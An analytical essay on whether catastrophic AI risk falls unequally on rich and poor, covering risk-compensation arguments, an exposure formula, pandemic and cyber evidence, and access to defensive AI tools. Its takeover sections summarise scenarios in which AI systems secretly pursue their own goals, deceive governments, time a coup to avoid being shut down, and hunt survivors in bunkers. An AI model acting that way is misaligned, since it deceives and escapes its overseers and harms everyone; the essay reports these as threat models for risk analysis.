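# Is exposure to catastrophic AI risk unevenly distributed?

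## Why it matters who is exposed

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause or enable an event that kills or ruins people on a mass scale (an AI catastrophe). Researchers often sort these risks by cause. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, distinguishes misuse, misalignment and systemic risk. Misuse is when people use AI to do harm, for example by designing a pathogen or attacking a power grid. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what its makers wanted. Systemic risk is harm that builds up, without anyone intending it, as AI changes economies and politics.

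Much of the research on catastrophic AI risk is about how likely it is and how to prevent it. Who would bear the risk is a separate question. People's wealth, where they live and how well their governments function affect who survives an ordinary disaster. It is unsettled whether they would also affect who survives an AI catastrophe. The answer matters to the argument that, because AI development puts everyone at risk, everyone has a claim to part of the financial gains.

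### The girl in the village

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) consider what governments should aim for if machines become far more intelligent than humans. They start from the premise that building such machines carries some risk to humanity's survival, and that every living person would bear this risk, even without having taken part in the project or agreed to it. Their example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would still share the risk. They argue that fairness therefore requires that she also get "some commensurate portion of the benefits" if things turn out well.

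In economics, an externality is a cost that one party's activity imposes on outsiders. Bostrom and colleagues think policymakers often overlook externalities of risk in other fields too, so they generalize the example into a Risk Compensation Principle. It urges policymakers who aim at the public good to consider arranging compensation for people put at risk by someone else's activity. This would compensate people for "probabilistic harm", meaning the risk they bear, whether or not the harm occurs.

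Compensation is usually paid for harm, not for exposure to risk. A driver who runs someone over pays after the accident, while one who speeds past a hundred people without hitting anyone may be fined but pays those people nothing. Bostrom and colleagues argue that compensating people for risk is especially important when payment afterwards would fail because the victim is dead, the perpetrator lacks funds or insurance, or something else prevents it. A large AI catastrophe could easily meet all of these conditions. No company could compensate for the deaths of several million people, and in the worst case nobody would be left to pay or be paid. So people exposed to this risk can be compensated only in futures where the catastrophe does not happen, which are also the futures with gains to share.

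Bostrom and colleagues argue only that anyone who already gives fairness some weight should, in this situation, want benefits to reach everybody at risk. They don't defend fairness itself, so the argument doesn't apply to readers who give it no weight. They also warn, in a footnote, that applying the principle too zealously could prevent useful experiments. An innovator who must pay for the risks that others bear, but collects nothing for the benefits that others enjoy, may face worse incentives than one who neither pays for the risks nor collects for the benefits. That seems a good reason to be careful about the size and form of the payment, but a weaker reason for paying nothing, especially if the payment comes out of profits that only a successful developer would have.

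The argument is mostly absent from the wider debate on sharing AI's benefits. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, sort the usual motives into three: economic growth in poorer countries, nations' control over their own technology, and the geopolitical interests of the leading AI states. Compensation for imposed risk is not among them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, base their claim that everyone should benefit materially from advanced technology on five other arguments. They mention the imposition of risk only in a list of further arguments that they do not develop.

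But an argument from risk also applies to people who are not in need. A banker in Zurich has a claim, as does a girl in Azerbaijan, to the extent that each is at risk. A claim based on need weakens as the need is met, which Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede about their own argument from human rights.

### All at risk, or all equally at risk?

Bostrom and colleagues say that all humans would bear the risk, but they do not say that all would bear it equally. They don't need to if their conclusion is only that everyone should get something, which leaves open how much each person should get. When they restate the point as a policy aim, which they call "universal benefit", they ask that everybody alive at the transition get "some share of the benefit". A flat payment would satisfy that aim, as would a very small one.

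"Commensurate" is a more demanding word, because a portion commensurate with a risk must be larger when the risk is larger. The Risk Compensation Principle also supports this, since a payment for probabilistic harm that ignored the probability would be hard to distinguish from a gift. The philosopher John Broome, whom Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote, holds that equal claims require equal satisfaction, that stronger claims require more than weaker ones, and that even weak claims require some. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh apply his rule to people who contributed to a technology, but it also applies to people whom the technology endangers. If the girl faces a greater risk than the banker, she should get more, but he should still get something.

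Broome's rule, though, implies only that people who run more risk should get more money. It doesn't specify how much more. Concluding that someone who runs three times the risk should get three times the money requires a further assumption, that compensation should rise in proportion to risk. This assumption is natural, and it is the only one that makes the argument precise enough to calculate with, but a person could reject it and still accept everything Bostrom and colleagues say.

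### Terms for measuring it

Most of the vocabulary comes from research on disasters such as floods and earthquakes. A *hazard* is one kind of harmful event, such as an engineered pandemic or a long power grid failure. *Vulnerability* is a person's likelihood of dying if a given hazard strikes, divided by the average person's. Someone with a vulnerability of 2 is twice as likely to die as the average person.

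Different fields define *exposure* differently. In PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a reference guide to disaster terms, it means the people, buildings and other assets in a hazard-prone area. A house on a flood plain is exposed, and how badly a flood would damage it depends on its vulnerability. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts and told them that exposure is the extent to which an actor's people, operations and assets interact with AI systems or depend on them. The paper treats exposure as one of two components of vulnerability. The other is sensitivity, or how much harm the actor would suffer.

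For a question about compensation, exposure has to mean a person's total chance of death or other grave loss from AI catastrophe, across all hazards, because the girl's claim rests on her whole risk. Neither sense quite captures this. Where she lives and how much she depends on computers still matter, because they raise or lower her vulnerability to each hazard.

Writers differ widely on how large an event must be to count as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold at more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss, with separate tests for intangible harms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million fatalities as an example. Grey and Segerie set the threshold at about 10% of the world's population affected. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations'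 disaster office, Sundaram and Mani (2025) cite a loss of at least 10% and up to 25% of the population, and add that no definition is settled. Ten percent of humanity is roughly 800 million people, so the highest of these thresholds for deaths is some 800 times the lowest. A million deaths could all occur in one city, but 800 million could not, so a lower threshold includes more of the events that would harm people unequally.

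For the question of who bears the risk, whether an AI catastrophe leaves survivors is a more useful distinction than the common one between existential and merely catastrophic risk. An *extinction-level outcome* is an AI catastrophe that leaves no human survivors. A *survivable catastrophe* is one that some people live through, whether it kills a million or nearly everyone. Grey and Segerie count as existential any outcome from which humanity could never recover its full potential, including a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. People would live through such a regime, and there is no reason to think they would all suffer equally.

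### The formula

With these terms, a person's exposure is a sum over hazards. For each hazard, multiply the probability that it strikes, the average fatality rate if it does, and that person's vulnerability to it. Then add up the results:

**exposure = sum over all hazards of (probability × average fatality rate × vulnerability)**

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, similarly write existential risk as hazard times vulnerability times exposure, partly to shift attention from spectacular triggering events to the weaknesses in human societies that let those events do damage. PreventionWeb's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015) treats disaster risk as a function of the same three factors. Both describe the risk to a society or to humanity, whereas the formula above describes the risk to one person and counts location as part of vulnerability.

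Suppose a girl and a banker each represent half of a population. An engineered pandemic has a 10% chance of striking in their lifetimes and an average fatality rate of 5%. The girl lives hours from a hospital and has a vulnerability of 1.5. The banker lives ten minutes from a very good one and has a vulnerability of 0.5. All of these numbers are invented.

- The girl's exposure is 0.10 × 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.0075, or 0.75%.
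- The banker's exposure is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

Their vulnerabilities average 1, as they must by definition. So vulnerability governs who dies, while the probability and the fatality rate govern how many.

The deadlier a hazard is, the less people's vulnerability to it can differ. Nobody's chance of dying can exceed 100%, so nobody's vulnerability can exceed 1 divided by the average fatality rate. At a fatality rate of 5%, the maximum is 20, which allows huge differences between people. At 80%, the maximum is 1.25, and if everyone in the girl's half died, 60% of the banker's half would have to die too. At 100%, everyone dies, so everyone's vulnerability is exactly 1.

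The formula adds up hazards, which works when the chances are small but overstates the total when they are large, because a person can die only once. For example, two independent hazards that each carry a 30% chance of death carry a combined chance of 51%, not the 60% that addition gives. The hazards are also unlikely to be independent, since Saeri and colleagues expect catastrophic outcomes from different AI risks to be correlated. The formula also covers only deaths. To cover lost livelihoods or lost political power, one would replace the fatality rate with the rate of that loss, and then decide how much of it is as bad as one death.

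### Shares in proportion to exposure

The *windfall* is the exceptionally large profits that advanced AI might bring its owners. A person's *exposure-proportional share* is the fraction of the windfall equal to their exposure divided by the sum of everyone's exposure. If the girl and the banker had $1,000 to divide, she would get $750 and he would get $250, whereas an equal split would give them $500 each. Exposure-proportional shares follow from reading "commensurate" literally and adding the straight-line assumption. Bostrom and colleagues do not propose this scheme, and there are other ways to divide a windfall.

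These shares are easier to estimate than they look, because they depend only on how people's exposures compare, not on how likely an AI catastrophe is, which nobody knows. If every hazard were twice as likely, the girl would still get $750. But the shares do depend on the mix of hazards. If the pandemic were replaced by a power failure that lasted for months, the banker might be the one at 1.5, because his food, water and salary all reach him through networks. The girl's family might be at 0.5 if it keeps animals and draws water from a well. The same formula would then give the banker the $750.

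There are three main views on how exposure actually falls:

- Exposure is equal, because the outcomes that make up most of the risk would kill everyone.
- Exposure is worst for poor people and for people in weak states, who have the least protection when anything goes wrong.
- Exposure is worst for people who depend on digital systems, because those systems are what an AI catastrophe would most readily break or turn against them.

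Each of the last two views has some support at first sight. PreventionWeb reports that the human toll of disasters falls overwhelmingly on low- and middle-income countries. But experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated information, finance and national security as the sectors most vulnerable to AI risks. They rated agriculture, which many of the world's poorest people depend on for their living, as less vulnerable.

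Whether someone believes exposure is equal depends on how much of the total risk they attribute to extinction, because extinction would kill everyone. The disagreement over whether poor people or digitally dependent people are more exposed concerns catastrophes that some people would survive. It also depends on which hazards would cause them, since a pandemic and a power grid failure would kill different people. Shelters, remote land and money complicate every view, if they work. Even agreement on who would die might still not settle how the risk is shared, because people can disagree about whether to count lost work and lost influence, and about whether the same chance of death is the same loss for a girl as for a banker.

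## The case that everyone is equally exposed

The view that exposure is equal depends mainly on one scenario, in which an AI system far more capable than humanity, usually called a superintelligence, takes control of the world and nobody survives. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state this claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If they are right, a banker in Zurich is as likely to die this way as a girl in a poor village, because his money, hospital and government do not lower his risk.

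### Why there would be nowhere to hide

Most disasters leave survivors, partly because nothing pursues the people who escape the initial harm. An asteroid strikes one place, and the dust it throws up eventually settles. A natural virus spreads through contact, so a person who meets nobody doesn't catch it. Someone with a good shelter and enough food only has to wait. A. Nobody, writing under a pseudonym in an Effective Altruism Forum essay on whether billionaires could survive an AI takeover, accepts that the very rich could sit out most catastrophes this way. That may overestimate shelters, but it makes the contrast with an AI takeover clear.

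A. Nobody argues that a hostile AI could look for survivors by combining phone locations, card payments and government registers with satellite images and drones that detect body heat. Even a secret bunker has a builder, a supplier and a source of power, all of which leave traces. Once the AI found the bunker, it could break in, take over the ventilation or starve the occupants out. This differs from a pandemic, whose last survivors may be fairly safe because the virus runs short of people to infect. An AI with a fixed number of drones could use more of them on each person who remained, so the last survivors would not be safe.

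An AI could kill everyone without targeting anyone, by making the planet unliveable. A system pursuing as much energy and material as possible might build over farmland and poison the air and water, regardless of whether people died. A. Nobody thinks the billionaire in a bunker would "simply be the last human to die". People in shelters would still depend on stored food, spare parts and air filters that they couldn't replace.

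Waiting in a shelter also helps only if conditions outside improve. After an asteroid strike, sunlight returns and survivors can plant crops. After a takeover, the AI would still control the surface and would probably grow more capable every year. Ten years of food would only delay the shelter owner's death.

A. Nobody is less convincing on why an AI would pursue the last few people. A. Nobody argues that even one survivor poses some tiny risk, and that a rational system would remove it. But a rational system would stop searching once finding another person took more effort than removing that person's threat was worth. A better answer is that the search might take almost no effort for a system that already ran millions of robots, and that a ruined environment would kill anyone the search missed. A. Nobody also reports that ChatGPT agreed that nobody could survive, but this adds little because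 the prompt told it to assume an AI that wanted no survivors.

### The ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors, describes such a takeover step by step. In one of its two endings, the United States and China keep racing and humanity dies out. Each country's most capable AI secretly pursues its own goals, and the two systems propose that a joint successor, Consensus-1, replace them both. The governments believe it will serve both countries, but it actually serves the two AIs.

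Robot factories then fill special economic zones and large parts of the ocean, and later spread over prairies and icecaps. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. The weapons spread without symptoms until almost everyone carries them, and a chemical spray then triggers them. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors, such as preppers in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

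By the time the attack begins, factories already occupy much of the remote land where people might have hidden, and tools for hunting survivors may already exist because governments wanted them for other purposes. For example, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that an AI might design undersea drones for the earlier arms race to find and follow enemy nuclear submarines, and they guess that a few thousand would be enough. A submarine is about the best hiding place a state can build, so if drones could follow submarines, a private bunker at a fixed location would offer little protection.

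A scenario is not evidence that these things will happen. Lifland told the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. He acknowledged that vague claims are more likely to be true, but thought specific hypotheses were worth working through even when a particular one is unlikely. Few accounts are this specific. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* criticizes most discussion of extinction from AI as vague, with few concrete steps from current systems to a catastrophe. *AI 2027* describes such steps, so critics can dispute them one at a time.

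Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that a world with the technology for such a biological attack would also have defences far beyond today's, so the attack is much less certain to succeed than the scenario suggests. He also wants individuals to have their own loyal AI systems. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo objects that humanity never learns to build loyal systems in this ending, and that the defenders' best AI is on the attackers' side.

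So the dispute is largely about whether people would have any capable AI that was loyal to them. If they did, the claim that everyone is equally exposed would be hard to defend, because some people would surely get those defences before others, as the banker probably would before the girl.

### What OpenAI's leaders said about bunkers

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, could afford any shelter he liked. Business Insider reports that when an interviewer at a Wall Street Journal event asked whether he had a bunker because of AI, he said he had "structures" but not a bunker. He said none of it would help if artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) went wrong. He also called the question ridiculous. In early 2023, he described the bad case as "lights-out for all of us" (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future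 is both*).

A quick answer on a stage is weak evidence about what would happen. But Altman has had a reputation for preparing for disasters, so he did not dismiss shelters in general.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told his team in 2023 that they would definitely build a bunker before releasing AGI, according to excerpts from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* that Fortune (2025) describes. He thought governments everywhere would want the technology badly enough to put its makers in danger, whereas Altman was talking about danger from the AI itself. They could both be right, because a bunker might protect a few scientists from soldiers or spies during a human struggle over AI but become useless if the AI then turned on everyone.

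### Beck's smog and Curran's objection

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck made an older argument for equal exposure, about pollution and nuclear power. In *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the first chapter of *Risk Society* (1986), he claimed that conflicts over who gets wealth were giving way to conflicts over who bears risk. He wrote that "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic", because wealth stays with its owners while pollutants travel through air, water and food that rich and poor share.

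Beck also described a boomerang effect, in which risks eventually reach the people who create or profit from them. Rich countries, for example, move dangerous chemical production abroad and then import the pesticides in fruit and tea. His extreme case was a nuclear world war, which would destroy the aggressor along with everyone else. A hostile superintelligence would likewise kill the executives and investors of AI companies, who couldn't avoid the danger the way most polluters can by living upwind of their factories.

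But Beck did not think that modern risks were already equal. He wrote that risks had long been concentrated among the poor, and that some still were. For example, unskilled workers lose their jobs more often, and cheap housing stands near factories. He saw the same pattern between countries and gave the example of Bhopal, India, where a toxic cloud from a chemical factory killed 3,000 people within days, according to a magazine report he quotes.

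Beck thought that as hazards grow, people have fewer private ways to escape them. Well-informed shoppers can avoid some contaminated food, for example, but they share a water supply with everyone else.

Contrary to Beck, the sociologist Dean Curran argues in his doctoral thesis, *The Social Production and Distribution of Risk* (2013), that the growth of modern risks tends to make class inequalities worse. His cases are environmental damage and financial risk. In *Risk society and the distribution of bads* (2013), Curran traces Beck's rejection of class to his picture of risk as catastrophic and the same for all. If risk comes in degrees, people with money can pay to reduce their share. A reviewer of Curran's later book for LSE (2017) also notes that Curran gives gradations of risk more weight than Beck did.

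Beck's side replied that Curran had looked only at risks to individuals. He had overlooked systemic risks, which involve states, companies, science and law, and how individual and systemic risks depend on each other. This is a fair point, since a rich family can move to safety only while a safer place exists and roads and banks still work. But the same reply held that "class" is too weak a word for how unequal the world of risk has become, so it hardly supports the claim that everyone is equally exposed. Curran (2018) later wrote in *Beck's creative challenge to class analysis* that Beck's influence on the study of class did not come mainly from people accepting his original claims.

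Curran's objection is strong when applied to smog, because some streets have cleaner air than others and people will pay more to live on them. It is weak when applied to extinction, because nobody could avoid that by living somewhere else. The argument that everyone is equally exposed therefore withstands the objection only for AI catastrophes that leave no survivors.

### A takeover that fails or stops short

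An AI might try to take over and fail. In the winter of 2027, the American system in *AI 2027* could already attempt a coup, but it holds back because people could probably still "pull the plug". Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that humans still have nuclear weapons and a lead in physical capabilities, and that the AI cares more about reliability than speed. It loses very little by waiting a few years.

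This patience supports the equality view, because an AI that attacks only when it is sure it can finish the attack will rarely leave survivors. But an AI might act while its chances were still poor if it expected its developer to shut it down next month or a rival system to overtake it.

People would live through many of those attempts, and the harm would probably be uneven. Beck (2006), in *Living in the world risk society*, distinguished dangers that arise as side effects from catastrophes that somebody causes on purpose by exploiting a society's weak points. Smog harms whoever is there, whereas an attacker picks targets. An AI trying to seize power would have most reason to strike the people able to stop it, who could include those at military bases, in governments and on the staff of data centres. Attacking the girl's village would be a waste of effort, though she might still go hungry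 if trade collapsed, or she might hardly notice. An AI might also win and then leave people alone in places it had no use for, but nobody can say with any confidence which places those would be.

If an attack killed nearly everyone, exposure to it would be almost equal for all but the few people who were protected. Suppose that an AI killed 99.9% of humanity and that the remaining 8 million people had shelters certain to protect them. The sheltered people would have a vulnerability of 0, and everyone else would have a vulnerability of 1 divided by 0.999, or about 1.001. If this were the only hazard, an exposure-proportional share would give the sheltered people nothing and raise everyone else's payment by about 0.1%. Whether drones could find every bunker would therefore greatly affect the claim of a banker who owns one, but would barely change the girl's.

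Extinction could also be slow. A. Nobody suggests that an AI might spread a sterilizing agent and let humanity die of old age within a century, or take over all paid work and the food supply until people starved. Sterilization would not kill anyone now alive, and the loss would fall mostly on people who still hoped to have children. In the starvation case, a family with land and animals would outlast one that bought all its food, although A. Nobody expects that the AI could wait for them to die. Everyone would have the same chance of dying, but some would die later than others.

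Exposure depends on age even if extinction is sudden. If it came thirty years from now, a man who is 80 today would almost certainly have died of something else, while his ten-year-old granddaughter would probably still be alive, so her exposure today is much higher than his. If it came next year, the gap would nearly vanish. Paying only the people alive when superintelligence arrives would avoid most of this problem, because all of them would have been exposed if things had gone badly. Bostrom and colleagues' aim of universal benefit would allow this.

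## The case that poor people and weak states are more exposed

An AI catastrophe that left survivors would hurt many of them by damaging ordinary systems such as power grids, hospitals and water supplies. Governments differ greatly in *state capacity*, which here means their ability to prevent, withstand and quickly repair such damage. People whose government has little state capacity are often also too poor to buy their own protection.

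### What a capable state does

Suppose a criminal group uses identical AI-enabled attacks to shut down two power grids, one in a rich country and one in a poor country. In the rich country, security staff trace the intrusion within hours, engineers restore power in three days because they have practised restarting the grid, and hospitals run on generators until then. In the poor country, nobody monitors the network, the few people who understand the control software work for a contractor abroad, and the power stays off for five weeks. By then the water is unsafe and many clinics have closed, so most of the deaths would probably be in the poor country.

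Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call this kind of protection adaptation, meaning anything that reduces the expected harm from an AI capability once it exists and has spread. In their terms, a society can make harmful uses harder or more costly to attempt (avoidance), stop an attempt from succeeding (defence), or limit the damage afterwards (remedy). For attacks on infrastructure, their examples include better detection of intruders, AI systems that find and fix security flaws, backup power for hospitals, and drills for restarting the grid.

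Bernardi and colleagues say that adaptation depends on organisations' technical, financial and institutional capacities, and nearly everything on their list needs money or trained staff. They do not compare countries, however.

Their reason for wanting more adaptation also suggests that weak states will fall further behind. An AI company that withholds a dangerous capability, or builds in safeguards, protects the girl and the banker alike. But this works less well as AI gets cheaper to build. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3, an early language model, took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Once many groups can build a dangerous system, restrictions on the leading companies protect people less, and people depend more on their own country's defences.

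Some of those defences depend on relationships. For example, rebels might use AI against a new government formed after a civil war, flooding people's phones with fake recordings of its ministers in a dozen languages. An established government might know whom to call at the AI company or the social network, and many of its citizens would believe its denials. The new government would have no such contacts and would have had little time to earn trust. If it responded with force, the war could restart.

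*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how well a country could cope with AI-enabled cyber, chemical and biological attacks. Its suggested indicators include income per head, tax revenue as a share of the economy, how much of the country's territory the government controls, and stockpiles of medical supplies. Another is the number of people who use GitHub, a website where programmers share code, as a rough guide to how many cybersecurity professionals a country has.

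So far they have tried the framework only on Australia, and they didn't give the country an overall score, partly because they had no comparable results for others. The framework therefore gives reasons to expect poor countries to do worse but doesn't show that they would. One of its indicators, heavy reliance on digital services, points the other way because it makes a country more vulnerable to cyberattacks.

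A weak state might also face fewer attacks. Extortionists usually prefer victims who can pay, and a country with few skilled programmers may have few people able to misuse AI. But an armed group that already operates there might need only modest help from AI to do a lot of damage, and Gandhi and colleagues count such groups as a vulnerability. Developing countries also differ greatly from one another. India has a large software industry and a central bank that advises lenders on AI-enabled attacks, whereas the Democratic Republic of Congo has far less of either kind of expertise and has armed groups that its government can't control.

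State capacity also matters after the harm, when victims seek compensation. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, points out that countries' courts and institutions differ widely in what they can do, and that relying on private insurance could entrench unequal access to compensation where insurance markets are weak. So the people least protected from an AI catastrophe may also be the least likely to be compensated afterwards. That somewhat strengthens the case for compensating them for the risk beforehand.

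### Copying and buying defences

Perhaps weak states can copy other people's defences instead of developing their own. After the September 11 attacks, airports around the world adopted similar security checks. Some defences against AI would spread even more easily. For example, if one country found a reliable way to mark AI-generated video, other countries could use it almost at once, because the method would mostly be code.

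But the rich country in the power grid example relied mostly on protections other than code. A health ministry can copy another country's pandemic plan in an afternoon, but the plan only works if laboratories can test samples, trucks can deliver medicine, and people believe the ministry when it tells them to stay at home. These things take years to build, and some governments have been trying for decades.

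Buying defences is more promising. A bank in Nairobi can use the same security software as a bank in Zurich, and a government can hire foreign engineers. But money limits how much a country can buy. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), told countries to budget for AI-related cybersecurity because "patching costs money", according to The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*. A government that struggles to pay its nurses may not set that money aside.

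A country that buys its defences also depends on the seller and the seller's government. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. It called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access.

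The episode shows that a defence bought from abroad can disappear within hours, for reasons the buyer has no say in. A country with plenty of its own security engineers would cope better with losing the software than one that had bought it because it had no such engineers. The episode doesn't show that poor countries are treated worse, since Americans and Europeans lost access too.

### Who got Mythos

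Two months earlier, Anthropic had to decide who would get a new defensive tool first. On April 7 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, even when used by non-experts (IMF, *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks*, 2026). One flaw it found had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, IMF note, 2026).

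Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through its Project Glasswing programme, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Fortune (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among the first partners, all of them American, and reports that roughly 40 more organisations got access.

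Companies in poorer countries asked to join the programme. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reports that several Indian payment firms requested access. Capitec, South Africa's largest retail bank by customer numbers, also applied and was in talks with Anthropic by late April, according to TechCentral's *Mythos forces South African banks onto high alert*. Most of the country's other big banks were outside the programme. Standard Bank, for example, followed Mythos through public information and relied on security firms that were testing advanced AI tools.

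But banks in rich countries were waiting for access to Mythos too. Senior European banking and regulatory sources told Reuters they knew of no European financial institution that had it, according to TechCentral. British banks got access at the end of April, according to Computer Weekly. PYMNTS's *Mistral Plans Cybersecurity Tool for Banks Cut off From Mythos* (2026) reports that banks elsewhere in Europe still lacked it in mid-May and were at a disadvantage as a result. So for several weeks a bank in Frankfurt was no better placed than one in Johannesburg, because access was largely limited to American companies.

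Europe did have more ways to respond. The French AI company Mistral was discussing an alternative to Mythos with European banks, and euro-area finance ministers were demanding access to Mythos, with some chance of success because they represent a large market. A small, poor country has no comparable AI company, and its finance minister would find it harder to get a meeting about access.

In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). These included operators of power, water and healthcare systems, which matter more to survival than banks do. India was one of the countries, but officials quoted in *India secures early access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* said fewer than ten Indian organisations had access. Anthropic's announcement did not list the countries, so it is unclear how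 many other poor countries were included. OpenAI also restricted the cyber version of its GPT-5.5 model, though the IMF notes that OpenAI's approach emphasised getting such tools to defenders quickly and at scale.

Counting partners by country probably exaggerates the inequality. Many of the new partners maintain software that organisations around the world use, and Anthropic says most of them provide critical infrastructure to many other countries. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a clinic in Malawi that uses Windows gets the fix without being a partner. By June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

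The clinic still has to install the fix, though. Adrian and colleagues think poorer economies face similar exposure through shared software but often have fewer defensive resources and may install fixes later. The delay is dangerous because attackers can study a fix to find the flaw in the old version. Attackers have also become faster. Adrian and colleagues cite the security company CrowdStrike, which found that intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from one compromised machine to others in the same network, 65% less than a year earlier. An organisation with only one security technician can't respond that quickly after the technician has gone home.

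Poorer economies also rely more on small suppliers for custom-built financial software, which can mean slower fixes. Adrian and colleagues say custom software has a partial advantage because AI is less effective at attacking it than widely used systems, but they expect the difference in defences to matter more as attackers get better tools.

The IMF concludes that developing economies "may be disproportionately exposed" because attackers could target regions with weaker defences. "May" seems right, because the IMF has evidence that defences are uneven but not that AI-enabled attacks have done more harm in developing economies. Its evidence includes a survey of central banks and regulators in those economies, which found that cybersecurity policies were often insufficient. Most of the evidence concerns banks, and although a long banking failure could ruin people, this is little help in predicting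 who would die.

Weak defences in one country can endanger others. Georgieva argued that rich countries must find a way to help poorer ones defend themselves, because attackers will use any big weakness in a connected financial system. Similarly, a country without good laboratories may not notice an outbreak until it has spread abroad. So some of the risk from low state capacity falls on people in strong states, which narrows the gap in exposure between them and people in weak states.

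### The influenza of 1918

Pandemics offer much better evidence than cyberattacks, because they have killed millions of people in rich and poor countries alike. For *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality* (2006), Murray, Lopez and colleagues collected death records for the 1918–20 influenza pandemic from every country that had good ones. They used these to calculate each country's excess mortality, which is how far deaths rose above the normal level. Excess mortality varied more than 30-fold between countries, and income per head explained much of the variation.

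They then used the relationship between deaths, income and latitude to estimate that a similar virus would have killed about 62 million people in 2004 (range 51 million to 81 million), with 96% of the deaths in the developing world.

Roughly 80% of people lived in developing countries in 2004. If they suffered 96% of the deaths, their average vulnerability was 0.96 ÷ 0.80, or 1.2. People in rich countries made up 20% of the population and suffered 4% of the deaths, so their average vulnerability was 0.04 ÷ 0.20, or 0.2. The average person in a developing country would then be six times as likely to die as the average person in a rich one.

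People in developing countries suffer nearly all the deaths, yet their figure is only 1.2 because they make up most of the world's population, which keeps the world average close to theirs. People in rich countries are much safer than average. Some poor countries would be much worse off than others.

The sixfold gap depends heavily on the model's prediction of low death rates in rich countries. According to CIDRAP's *Study: 1918-like pandemic now would kill 62 million*, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson pointed out that the predicted rates are a third of those in 1918, which he called "perhaps a rather optimistic conclusion". If death rates in rich countries were as high as in 1918, and the estimate for developing countries stayed the same, about 7.4 million people would die in rich countries instead of 2.5 million. Average vulnerability would then be about 0.56 in rich countries and 1.1 in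 developing countries, a twofold gap.

Death records from the 1918–19 influenza pandemic are also unreliable. Vital records put Japan's deaths at between 0.47% and 0.88% of the population. Chandra (2013), in *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan*, used population counts instead and estimated a loss of about 3.6% to 3.7%, similar to other parts of Asia. If poor places left more deaths unrecorded than rich ones did, the real gap in death rates was wider than the records suggest. But Japan was richer than most of Asia at the time, and on Chandra's figures its wealth doesn't seem to have protected it much.

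A link between income and death rates also doesn't show what kept people alive. The highest death rate, in central India, was nearly 40 times the lowest, in Denmark. History News Network's *World Death Toll Of a Flu Pandemic Would Be 62 Million* says the reason is unknown but may involve nutrition and crowding. If people died because they were hungry and lived close together, a better government would have helped them only slowly, by making the country richer.

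Differences in health mattered within a rich country too. *Influenza and Pneumonia Mortality in 66 Large Cities in the United States* (Acuna-Soto, Viboud and Chowell, 2011) found that cities with higher pneumonia death rates in ordinary years also tended to have higher rates during the pandemic. The rank correlation was 0.64 to 0.72, where 1 would mean that the cities came in the same order both times. So the pandemic seems to have been worst where people's lungs, homes or hospitals were already bad.

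### COVID-19

COVID-19 fits the pattern less neatly. Many of the poorest countries reported few deaths, partly because they failed to record many of them and partly because their populations are young. The disease was far more dangerous to old people, and the median age is about 15 in Niger, compared with about 45 in Germany. Some middle-income countries, such as Peru and Bulgaria, had among the highest rates of excess deaths, a measure that includes deaths nobody recorded as COVID-19. These countries had older populations than the poorest countries and weaker health systems than the richest.

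Youth and poverty therefore had opposite effects on risk. The girl in the village was safer than the banker because she was young. If they had been the same age, she would probably have been in more danger, because seriously ill patients in poor countries were less likely to get oxygen or a hospital bed. If a disease were equally dangerous at every age, her youth would not protect her, and she would still be less likely to get that care.

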